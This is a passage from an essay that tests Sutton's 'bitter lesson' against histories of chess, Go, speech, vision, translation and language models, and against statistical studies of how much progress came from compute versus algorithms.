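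Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero's search gained more from extra thinking time than alpha-beta did, and they questioned the belief that alpha-beta was inherently superior for chess. Since then, engines that combine alpha-beta with a learned evaluation have done better in tournaments. Stockfish, which is one of these, beat the newcomer Reckless by 59 to 41 in the TCEC final of early 2026 and won its twelfth consecutive TCEC title, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Leela, the engine closest to AlphaZero, came third in the preceding league. As of June 2026, Stockfish had also won every main Chess.com event since 2020, according to Wikipedia's *Stockfish (chess)*. Leela relies on graphics processors (GPUs) and Stockfish on ordinary processors (CPUs), so the ranking depends partly on the hardware that organisers provide.

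### Go before and after AlphaGo

For decades, the search methods that worked in chess failed in Go. A Go board has 361 points and a player can usually place a stone on most of the empty ones, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster than in chess. A rule for evaluating Go positions is also hard to write. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces, but in Go a stone's value depends on whether it will survive and what territory it will help surround. According to Sutton, researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge to avoid search, and all that effort proved "irrelevant, or worse".

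Monte Carlo tree search avoided the problem by not using a handwritten evaluation. In its basic form, the program plays random moves from a position to the end of the game, many times, and counts the wins. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 random games, the position scores 0.6 for Black. The program then plays more of its random games from the moves that have done well so far, which makes their scores more reliable.

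Two extensions of Monte-Carlo tree search made Gelly and Silver's program MoGo the first to reach master level on a small 9×9 board, as they describe in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Rapid Action Value Estimation in Computer Go*. By 2012, programs of this kind played at human master level and were beginning to challenge top professionals (Gelly, Kocsis and colleagues, *The grand challenge of computer Go*, 2012). This episode supports Sutton's view of the value of general methods that use computation, but not the idea that better performance requires giving up understanding, because anyone who can follow the counting of wins can understand the basic algorithm.

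DeepMind's AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks trained on millions of moves by human experts and then through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by self-play, with no human games or handwritten strategy. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that after 36 hours of training AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee, and that it later beat that version by 100 games to none. For that match, AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. The earlier version had needed several months of training and far more hardware, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*.

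AlphaGo Zero's result came from removing human examples rather than hand-designed components. AlphaGo's networks had learned which moves were good from records of human games, not from hand-written rules. People could explain those networks no better than AlphaGo Zero's, so removing the human games did not make the system harder to understand.

AlphaGo Zero also kept one piece of exact human knowledge, that the rules of Go stay the same if a player rotates or reflects the board. DeepMind used this symmetry to make eight training examples out of every position. AlphaZero did not use the symmetry, because it also had to play chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. A true assumption like this should save training data, but the two programs differed in other ways, so we can't tell from the match how much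 it saved.

### What Go knowledge was worth to KataGo

In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), David Wu tested more directly what human knowledge could add to AlphaZero's method. Wu's program, KataGo, also starts from random play and learns by self-play. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 GPUs. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs of the same type for about two weeks. In total, KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years and ELF used 74, about 50 times as much.

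Most of the ideas behind this saving were not about Go. Wu measured six of them by repeating the first two days of training with one removed each time, and calculating how much longer the reduced program had to train to reach the same strength:

| What Wu removed | Specific to Go? | Training time needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing quick and full searches, to finish more games | No | 1.37× |
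| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training targets | No | 1.25× |
| Passing a summary of the whole board to the network's layers | No | 1.60× |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30× |
| Also predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65× |
| Extra inputs about Go tactics, and two small shortcuts for ending games | Yes | 1.55× |

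The six factors multiply to about 9.1. If their effects are independent, the two Go-specific ones contribute a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones a factor of about 3.6. Wu thinks the true total is higher, because several of the techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

The ownership predictions give the network more detailed feedback. A game of Go produces only a win or a loss, after perhaps two hundred moves. If the network misjudged one corner of the board, that result does not show which one. When the network also has to predict the owner of every point, the error shows up in that corner, and training can correct it with fewer games. KataGo does not use these predictions to choose its moves. The extra inputs include the number of empty points next to a group of stones and whether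 the opponent can capture the group in a ladder, a sequence of forced moves.

Neither kind of Go knowledge restricts what the network can learn. The inputs are facts the program calculates from the rules, and training can reduce their influence if they don't matter. They should therefore speed up learning without lowering the strength the network can eventually reach, much like the true assumptions and soft preferences in learning theory. Wu found that the ownership and score targets still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the program was close to human professional strength. Later KataGo networks trained for over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times as long as the original, and still had the extra targets and hand-engineered inputs, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is weaker evidence, since developers may keep a feature that has stopped helping.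 The speedup may not carry over to other games. According to *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), the best way to divide compute between finishing more games and searching more deeply depends on the game.

Go knowledge reduced the compute needed to train KataGo by a factor of two or three, but it did not make the program's judgement understandable. People understand the ladder input exactly, but not how the network combines it with everything else. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes opponents trained specifically to defeat KataGo, which succeeded even though it was the strongest publicly available Go program. An Elo rating averages over ordinary games and does not reveal such weaknesses, so comparing systems by Elo leaves out one of the main reasons for wanting to understand them.

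### Which parts survived

| Program | Search | Evaluation | What people could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Hand-designed | Hand-designed | Both |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Hand-designed | Learned from human games and self-play | The search |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | Hand-designed | Learned from self-play | The search |
| KataGo, 2019 | Hand-designed | Learned from self-play, with some hand-designed inputs and targets | The search and the inputs |
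| Stockfish 19, 2026 | Hand-designed | Learned from positions scored by Leela, with some hand-designed inputs | The search and the inputs |

In both games, engineers replaced the handwritten evaluation but kept a search procedure that people had designed and understood. This suggests that the evaluation was probably replaced because it could not make use of extra compute, rather than because people understood it. A faster computer lets alpha-beta search look further ahead, but a rule about levering pawns does not improve until a person revises it.

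KataGo's search shows what people can still explain when the evaluation is opaque. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + n)

where V is the move's average score so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, and T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position. Suppose there are two legal moves. The search has tried move A 84 times, with a score of 0.55 and a probability of 0.7, and move B 16 times, with a score of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3. The formula gives 0.64 for A and 0.69 for B, so the program examines B next, although A looks better so far. Anyone can check this arithmetic. But V and P come from the network, and nobody can give a similar account of why it rated A at 0.55.

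These histories lack an important comparison with an evaluation that is both learned from data and readable by people. Stockfish's developers tuned the weights of their handwritten features partly by automatic methods, but people had chosen the features. The 90 Elo gap of 2020 therefore combines the losses from human design and from readability. It is at best an upper estimate of the Elo lost to readability alone at the time, because a better readable evaluation might have closed some of the gap.

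Games are also unusually favourable to learning. The rules are exact and the result is unambiguous, so a program can generate as many correctly scored examples as its computing power allows. KataGo's main run produced 4.2 million games. A hospital can't generate data this way, because it can't find out whether a simulated patient would really have recovered. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games remain instructive at every level.

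The exact rules also help search, the part of the system that people understand. Alpha-beta and Monte Carlo tree search can look many moves ahead because the rules determine exactly what position each move leads to. A program that had to predict the outcome of each step, and was right 99% of the time, would have about an 82% chance of predicting 20 steps in a row correctly and only a 37% chance for 100. Outside games, scarce training data may make hand-designed knowledge harder to replace, but the lack of exact rules may also make an understood search harder to keep.

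## Historical cases: speech, vision and language

Unlike chess and Go programs, which generate their own training data, programs for speech, vision and language learn from recordings, photographs and text that people had to make and often label. General methods in these fields therefore could not succeed until there was enough data as well as enough compute.

### The speech contest of the 1970s

Sutton describes a 1970s competition sponsored by the US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA). In his account, methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods that did much more computation. Records from the time do not match this account.

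ARPA's targets came from a 1971 study group, and Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list them. A program should accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It should handle 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences, and be ready to demonstrate in 1976. Four complete systems reached the final tests:

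| System | Sentences misinterpreted | Words the grammar allows next, on average | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 9% or 26%, depending on the grammar | 33 or 46 | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 56% | 196 | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 76% | 105 | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the targets. Its comparison with HWIM and SDC is rough, because their grammars allowed far more words at each point. Harpy and Hearsay-II shared a task and test data, but Hearsay-II's test covered only 22 sentences from one speaker.

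Harpy contained a lot of hand-built knowledge. People wrote the grammar, diagrammed the possible pronunciations of each word, and wrote "juncture rules" for how sounds change where two words meet, as when "did you" comes out as "didja". A program took 13 hours to combine all this into one network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence in one of its pronunciations. To recognise a recording, Harpy cut it into short segments and followed many paths at once, adding up how well each matched. After every segment, it dropped the paths whose scores had fallen too far behind the best one. With this method, called beam search, Harpy compared each segment with only about 3% of the nodes.

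Bruce Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes semi-automatic techniques for learning Harpy's sound templates and word forms from recordings. But the grammar and the juncture rules were human knowledge of the kind that Sutton says lost. Harpy won, and it also used the least computation of the four systems.

Erman and colleagues found it hard to say exactly why Harpy beat their own Hearsay-II, but suggested three main reasons. Harpy's compiled network made search so efficient that it could keep more alternatives under consideration, its juncture rules were better, and its builders had tested and tuned it for longer. The efficient search fits Sutton's argument, though the better rules count against it. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, called the project one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge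 had made a system both faster and more accurate.

The project's statistical system was Dragon, which James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated in 1974. According to Reddy, it got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69% for the older Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower. Dragon was not among the four systems in the final comparison. Lowerre designed Harpy after analysing Dragon and Hearsay-I. He kept Dragon's approach of putting all the knowledge into a single network, but removed the probabilities for moving from one node to the next.

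Participants later disagreed about whether Harpy belonged with the statistical systems or the rule-based ones. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) groups it with Dragon as a system built on one simple statistical principle. *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009) groups it with the systems based on templates and handwritten rules, and ranks Dragon above it. Jelinek led IBM's speech group, which attended the project's meetings but did not compete. His recollection is probably less reliable than the figures from the time, because he illustrates the contest with sentences about naval ships, but Harpy's task was retrieving documents.

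Hearsay-II was more ambitious and harder to predict. It consisted of independent programs, each specialising in something such as syllables or phrases, which posted guesses on a shared "blackboard" for the others to extend or reject. The team had written every program and could explain each one, but had to find out by experiment how well they worked together. Starting from the most promising stretch of words anywhere in the sentence gave a 33% error rate, against 53% for working from left to right. The teams behind HWIM and a fifth system, at the Stanford Research Institute, found that some forms of left-to-right search worked better in theirs. Erman and colleagues thought this was because Hearsay-II started from groups of words and the other systems from single words.

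### Hidden Markov models

The statistical methods won only in the following decade. IBM set up its speech group in 1972. According to Jelinek, it did so because it feared that customers would one day have all the computing power they needed, and someone had suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of it.

The group's main tool was the hidden Markov model, which Baker had also used in Dragon. The model represents a word as a series of states, roughly its successive sounds. At each moment the speaker is in one state and produces a sound that depends partly on chance, then either stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are called "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the sounds. The model consists of two sets of probabilities, one for which sound each state produces and one for whether the speaker stays or moves.

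In a toy version, there are only two sounds, a hum and a vowel. The word "no" has a state N, which produces a hum 80% of the time, followed by a state O, which produces a vowel 90% of the time. After each sound in the first state, the speaker is equally likely to stay there or move to the second, which lasts until the word ends. The recording contains two hums and then a vowel. The states could have been N, N, O, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.144, or N, O, O, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036. The total for "no" is 0.18. The same calculation for "on", with the states reversed, gives 0.0085, so the recording is about 21 times as likely if the word was "no".

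The recogniser then multiplies each word's score from the sounds by how likely the word was, given the words before it. If those words made "on" 30 times as likely as "no", it would choose "on" even though the sounds favoured "no". IBM estimated these likelihoods from trigrams, which are counts of how often a word follows a particular pair of words in a large collection of text. The linguist Stan Petrick had promised to "make a little grammar" for the purpose, but never did. Jelinek's group remained sure that a proper grammar would do better than trigrams, and in 1987 it paid for a collection of hand-parsed sentences to learn one from. The group also hoped that parts of speech would help predict the next word, but they did not.

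Training estimates the probabilities in a hidden Markov model from recordings and their transcripts, so nobody has to set them by hand. It starts from rough guesses, uses them to calculate how probable each sequence of states is for each recording, then recalculates the probabilities from those results and repeats the process. People need not mark where each sound begins. More recordings improve the estimates, whereas Harpy's juncture rules could improve only if someone rewrote them.

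By 1984, IBM had met its goal of recognising 5,000 words in close to real time, though speakers had to pause between words. Juang and Rabiner report that several later systems recognised 96% of words in continuous speech from any speaker, with a 1,000-word vocabulary and some grammatical constraints. Harpy had recognised 97% of words correctly, but its templates were tuned to each speaker, so the two figures are weak evidence of which approach was better in 1976.

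Much of a statistical speech recogniser was still designed by hand. Rabiner and Juang (2004), in *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech*, say that phonetic knowledge had brought "remarkably little success". Yet the recogniser they describe uses a list of about 50 phonemes and a pronunciation dictionary. It also summarises the sound as 39 numbers every hundredth of a second, using a method based partly on human hearing. People understood the learned part reasonably well too, since every probability had a definite meaning and mathematicians could prove that the training procedure converges. Speech recognition moved from written rules to learned numbers without much loss of understanding.

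### Neural networks in speech recognition

The larger loss came around 2010. Recognisers had used a mixture of bell curves to describe the sounds belonging to each state, and researchers replaced these curves with a neural network. They kept the states and the rest of the system, so the change resembles the one made to Stockfish in 2020. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups published the comparison in 2012. On Switchboard, a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, the system with bell curves got 23.6% of words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech. The system with the network got 16.1% wrong after training on the same recordings. The bell-curve system still got 17.1% wrong after training on 2,000 hours.

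The system with the more readable component therefore had an error rate 7.5 percentage points higher when both were trained on the same data, and more than six times the data did not quite close the gap. These figures do not show the difference at equal compute, because the network took much more computation to train. The bell curves were also only partly understood, since an engineer could say what each one represented, but a large system had far too many for anyone to predict its mistakes.

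Huang and colleagues describe how, for 30 years, engineers improved recognisers by applying hand-designed processing to the raw spectrum before passing it to the bell curves, although this discarded information. Neural networks did better with less processed input, so researchers went back to simpler features. The processing that had helped a weak learner hindered a stronger one, which is close to Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge first helps and later inhibits progress.

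By 2016, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues had reduced the Switchboard error rate to 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers (*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*). IBM researchers rejected the claim of parity in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), because expert transcribers they had asked for high-quality work had an error rate below 5.8%.

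OpenAI's Whisper moved further towards general methods. It learned from 680,000 hours of web audio, with transcripts that were often imperfect. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) reports that Whisper often matched systems tuned for a particular test. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026. The best gets 5.42% of English words wrong on average, and Whisper's third large version gets 7.44% wrong. These figures can't be compared directly with Switchboard results because they come from a different mix of recordings. Most of the top ten systems process the sound with a network that combines the transformer with convolution, so they keep one piece of built-in structure.

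The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes Alibaba's newest speech recogniser, which uses a large language model to produce the transcript. The model's knowledge helps it choose between words that sound the same, which Hearsay-II did with handwritten rules about grammar and meaning. The recogniser was trained on tens of millions of hours of data, and much of the human design now goes into preparing that data. For example, the team looks for rare technical terms, has a language model write sentences containing them, turns the sentences into artificial speech, and discards samples that the current recogniser transcribes with the wrong term.

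### Vision: SIFT and AlexNet

In vision, Sutton's examples of discarded human knowledge include SIFT, short for scale-invariant feature transform. David Lowe of the University of British Columbia designed it around 1999 to find the same physical point in different photographs. The program works as follows:

1. It blurs the photograph by increasing amounts and subtracts each version from the next, which makes spots and corners of different sizes stand out.
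2. It keeps a point if its value is higher or lower than those of all 26 neighbours: eight in the same image and nine in each of the two adjacent ones. It throws out faint points, and points along a straight edge, because nothing fixes their position along the edge.
3. It finds the main direction in which brightness changes around the point, and measures other directions relative to that one. Turning the photograph then makes no difference.
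4. It lays a 4 × 4 grid over the area around the point and records, for each square, how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
5. It rescales the 128 numbers to a standard length, so that a change in contrast has little effect.

A student can follow the reason for every step. But recognising objects took more than these steps. Entrants to the annual ImageNet contest had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on 1.2 million labelled examples. A typical entry computed features like SIFT all over the image, summarised them in one very long list of numbers, and, for each category, learned a weight for every number in the list.

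In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the program's five guesses. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3% with some training on extra images and 16.4% with the contest's data alone. The best entry with hand-designed features had an error rate of 26.2%, about ten points higher than AlexNet's at equal data. The hand-designed approach also seemed to have stalled, since the previous year's winner had an error rate of 25.8%.

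AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. SIFT could not have made the same use of the extra compute. Its 128 numbers leave out colour and the finer arrangement of light and dark, so a classifier trained only on them cannot use that information. The entrants could add other features for colour, but a person had to design each one. In the scaling formula, fixed features probably raised the floor E.

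AlexNet kept one strong assumption, the shared filters of convolution, because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it needs about 35,000 weights (96 × 11 × 11 × 3). A layer of the same size that connected every unit to every pixel would need about 44 billion. Networks without convolution later became competitive once they had enough data. The Toronto team also used human knowledge to alter the training images, mirroring them, cropping them at random and varying their colours, because none of these changes alters what the object is. Varying the colours alone reduced the error on the first guess by more than one percentage point.

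AlexNet replaced SIFT, a feature people understood, but the complete system it beat was already opaque. Those ten points therefore do not measure how much accuracy is lost by using a system people understand. A common version of the older system summarised each photograph as 32,768 numbers and learned a separate weight on each number for each of the 1,000 categories. That makes about 33 million weights, more than half as many as AlexNet had. Nobody could explain from those weights why the program mistook a particular dog for a wolf.

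Sutton also exaggerates when he writes that all of this is now discarded. Programs that reconstruct buildings in 3D from holiday photographs still use SIFT to match points between pictures, the job Lowe designed it for.

### Translation

Early translation programs consisted of dictionaries and rules. A rule might move an adjective that follows its noun in French to before the noun in English, so that "maison blanche" becomes "white house". Other rules covered exceptions, idioms and words with several meanings. Systran, the best-known commercial system, grew this way from the late 1960s.

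IBM's speech researchers started on translation in 1987, with nearly the same formula they had used for speech. To translate a French sentence F, the program looks for the English sentence E with the highest value of

P(F|E) × P(E)

where P(E) is how likely the English sentence is on its own, and P(F|E) is how likely it is to have F as its French translation. The program learned P(F|E) from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. Suppose it finds "la maison" opposite "the house" and "la fleur" opposite "the flower". "La" and "the" occur together in both pairs, so the program comes to link them, which leaves "maison" for "house" and "fleur" for "flower". No one has to supply a dictionary.

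In 1988 an anonymous reviewer rejected IBM's first results in statistical translation. Jelinek quotes the reviewer as writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." Rule-based systems remained competitive for some years. In ARPA's 1993 tests of French-to-English translation, judges rated IBM's system higher than the rule-based Systran for fluency (0.58 to 0.54) but lower for preserving the meaning (0.67 to 0.74). Google, which had used Systran for most languages, did not finish moving its translation service to its own statistical methods until 2007.

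Google changed methods again in 2016. Its statistical system had stored millions of short phrases with their translations and joined them together. A neural network took over, which converts the whole sentence into lists of numbers and then produces the translation piece by piece. Google asked people who knew both languages to rate translations from 0 to 6:

| Translation | Phrase-based system | Neural network | Human translator |
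|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 |

The network closed 58% to 87% of the gap to human translators in the six language directions Google tested. By 2024, large language models, which also write essays and computer code, were among the strongest entrants in the annual machine translation contest.

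Neither of the replaced systems was fully understood. After decades of additions, Systran's rules probably had the same problem as XCON's: each was readable, but no one could foresee how they would all interact. The phrase-based system was too large for anyone to understand as a whole, but an engineer could trace a bad translation to the phrases it came from and the documents that had supplied them. Switching to the neural network meant losing that ability and using far more computation, but Google got translations that scored about half a point higher on a six-point scale.

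### The linguists' pipeline inside a network

Programs that analysed text used to work in stages. One stage labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, the next worked out the grammatical structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which person "she" referred to. By the 1990s many of these stages learned from examples, though linguists had chosen the stages and could read each one's output. But later stages could not correct earlier mistakes. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

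In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick of Google examined whether BERT, an early language model, had developed similar stages. They left the model unchanged and trained small classifiers to predict linguistic labels from the numbers in its 24 layers. Information became available in the same order as in the old pipeline: parts of speech after about three layers on average, grammatical relations after about six, and what a pronoun refers to after about nine.

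Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", the early layers favoured the label "city" for Toronto. Later layers identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, and the label then changed to a sports team. A traditional pipeline could not have revised the earlier label. The linguists' categories therefore seem to have been useful, but the fixed order of the stages at least partly held their programs back.

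BERT's resemblance to a pipeline does not mean that researchers understand it. A classifier can find information in a layer even if the model never uses that information, and Jingcheng Niu and colleagues argued in 2022 that the evidence for a pipeline depends on how researchers measure it. BERT is also tiny by current standards. Even if the order holds, knowing that BERT processes grammar before it resolves pronouns is not enough to predict its output.

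### Are language models a case of the lesson?

Language models replaced handwritten grammars with one general procedure, predicting the next word, which improves with compute. This appears to be the clearest example of the lesson so far, but Sutton disagrees. In the interview with Patel, he objected that a model trained on text learns what people would say rather than what will happen, and that it has no goal in the world and gets no feedback from it on whether its answer was right. He also expects such models to run out of human text to train on.

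He continues the argument in a later interview with Sequoia Capital. According to the podcast's summary, he estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and calls synthetic data, meaning training material that programs generate, "a big mistake". He reasons that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations.

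Language models can be defended as an example of the bitter lesson because pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, is itself learning at scale. Nobody writes in the grammar or the facts, and the same procedure works for law, cookery and Python. Sutton's own examples support this defence. In his 2019 essay, he praises deep learning in speech for using "huge training sets", which were largely recordings that people had transcribed. AlexNet learned from photographs that people had labelled. If learning from human answers disqualifies language models, it should also disqualify much of his evidence on speech and vision.

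By late 2026, language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Human text contained none of those proofs, so learning from people has not limited the models to what people already knew. This counts against the strongest version of Sutton's objection. But developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that a checker accepts. That is a form of learning from experience, and it may explain much of the models' success, so the dispute remains unsettled. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. Developers usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so the continual learning that Sutton wants is still mostly missing.

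If Sutton is right, the successors to language models will learn from their own experience and depend less on human text, the one part of today's training that people can read.

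## Statistical studies: how much progress came from compute

Sutton chose chess, Go, speech and vision after general methods had won in all four, so these fields do not show how often such methods win. Examples from the whole of computing could support a different conclusion. Nielsen points out that operating systems and pocket calculators rely on classic symbolic techniques, not deep learning. He adds that algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress in factoring large whole numbers than Moore's law has. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) notes that success is easy to measure in all of Sutton's fields. Most organisations, by contrast, find it very hard to define their objectives.

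The lesson is also hard to refute. If a hand-built system still leads after ten years, a defender can reply that compute has not grown enough yet, because Sutton wrote "ultimately" without giving a date. The reinforcement learning researcher Csaba Szepesvári objects that nobody can predict which approach will work. Many general methods have failed too, and people can tell which one the lesson favors only after it has succeeded.

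Statistical studies reduce the selection problem by including ordinary systems as well as famous successes. They also quantify compute's contribution, which case histories rarely do.

### Five fields and their computers

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in compute corresponds to the same gain on that line.

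| Field | Data points | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained | Variation explained, comparing changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo higher | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo higher | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error 0.33°F lower | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points higher out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil drilling at BP | 33 | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 18% |

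The 88% for chess means the line's squared errors total 12% of those from guessing the average rating every time. Thompson and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for about half or more of the improvement in every field.

That conclusion is too strong, because two quantities that both rise over the years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. Chess programs gained about 38 Elo a year on average while their compute grew by 38% a year. Anything else that grew steadily, such as the hours programmers had spent refining their evaluations, might have fitted nearly as well. Thompson and colleagues therefore included an appendix comparing the change in performance from one data point to the next with the change in compute. Compute explains much less on this test (last column of the table), except in protein folding, where only four changes were available. The test is harsh, because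 programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine.

Thompson and colleagues rest their case for causation mainly on engineers' experiments. A weather service, for example, can run the same forecasting program for twice as long and check whether the forecast improves. Such experiments leave little doubt that compute helps, but they don't justify attributing as much of the progress to compute as the regression does. Two of the five protein programs are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, and the regression attributes to compute any improvement that came from AlphaFold 2's hand-designed geometric machinery.

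The appendix includes a fairer test for proteins, which gives one program more compute and changes nothing else. It uses Rosetta@home, which spreads its calculations over volunteers' computers. The text gives a gain of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in compute, but the fitted coefficients are ten times smaller, so it is unclear whether compute alone produces anything close to 6.7 points.

There is direct evidence from chess that software mattered more than the 88% suggests. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer, without Deep Blue's custom chips. They acknowledge that their figure for compute implicitly includes the algorithmic changes needed to use that compute.

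The chess line gives a rough way to convert a loss of strength into a compute multiplier. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in compute, the 90 Elo deficit of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation in 2020 corresponds to 10^(90/242), or about 2.4 times the compute. The 120 Elo that Kaufman discussed corresponds to 3.1 times, close to his guess of three to four. The 242 Elo figure includes some gains from better software, so the true multipliers are probably somewhat higher.

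### Citations to vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far a whole research field had followed Sutton's advice. They took a random sample of about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and scored it from 0 to 10 on five questions:

- Does it prefer learning to engineering?
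- Does it prefer search to rules of thumb?
- Will it improve with more compute?
- Is it general?
- Does it follow fundamental principles instead of imitating human thought?

The scores for learning and for improving with compute rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the score for search did not rise in the same way. Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its citations, year by year. Papers with higher scores had significantly more citations in 12 of the 20 years. The link was strongest for papers from 2015 to 2017. In 2017, one extra point out of 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. But even in those years the score explained at most 17% of the variation in citations, and for 2021 it explained almost none.

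Citations measure how much other researchers use or discuss a paper, and they can rise without any gain in performance. Once most of a field works on neural networks, there are more later papers that could cite a paper about them. A hand-designed method that was more accurate at equal compute could still have received fewer citations.

The scores are also doubtful, since no human expert checked them. The models were told that they were grading agreement with "The Bitter Lesson", and they had been trained on text written after deep learning succeeded. In a sample result, a model gave the paper that introduced the transformer 8 out of 10 for search, on the grounds that its attention mechanism "can be considered a form of search". The study is reasonable evidence that vision researchers changed their methods, though few people doubted this. It does not measure what the field gained or lost from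 the change.

### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Other researchers have tried to separate the two causes directly by estimating how much extra compute alone should have improved performance and attributing the rest of the improvement to better algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result, using about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from a scaling law for model size and amount of training text, then adds a yearly improvement that makes the same size and amount of text count for more. In the best fit, the compute needed halved about every eight months, so a result that took 8 units of compute would take 1 unit two years later.

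Over the whole period, this comes to a gain of about 22,000 times from better algorithms, while the compute developers used grew about ten million times. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, compute supplied roughly three-fifths of the combined growth. For vision, Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study by Erdil and Besiroglu, which attributed 25% to 70% of the gains to algorithms, 30% to 55% to compute and 10% to 30% to data.

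These estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article by Ho or one of his co-authors, puts the yearly gain for language models at 3 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times.

 

Part of the problem is the assumption that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. Developers with more compute may also have better algorithms, in which case the method would attribute progress to the wrong cause. The article cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times slower.

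"Algorithms" in these studies also means everything other than compute, which is why *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls the term misleading. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested how much of this non-compute progress comes from better training text. They combined publicly known model designs, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with collections of text from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newer text improved models as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and the newer designs as much as using 3.7 times.

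Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but replacing both together produced a gain of only about 15 times over the six years, so the improvements seem to overlap. Patel and Han also expect careful text selection to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer material. They think new model designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which their small runs could not show.

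Better text falls partly on each side of Sutton's contrast. People decide what good text is for, as Brooks would stress, but some newer collections use a trained classifier to choose it.

### Improvements that are worth more at large scale

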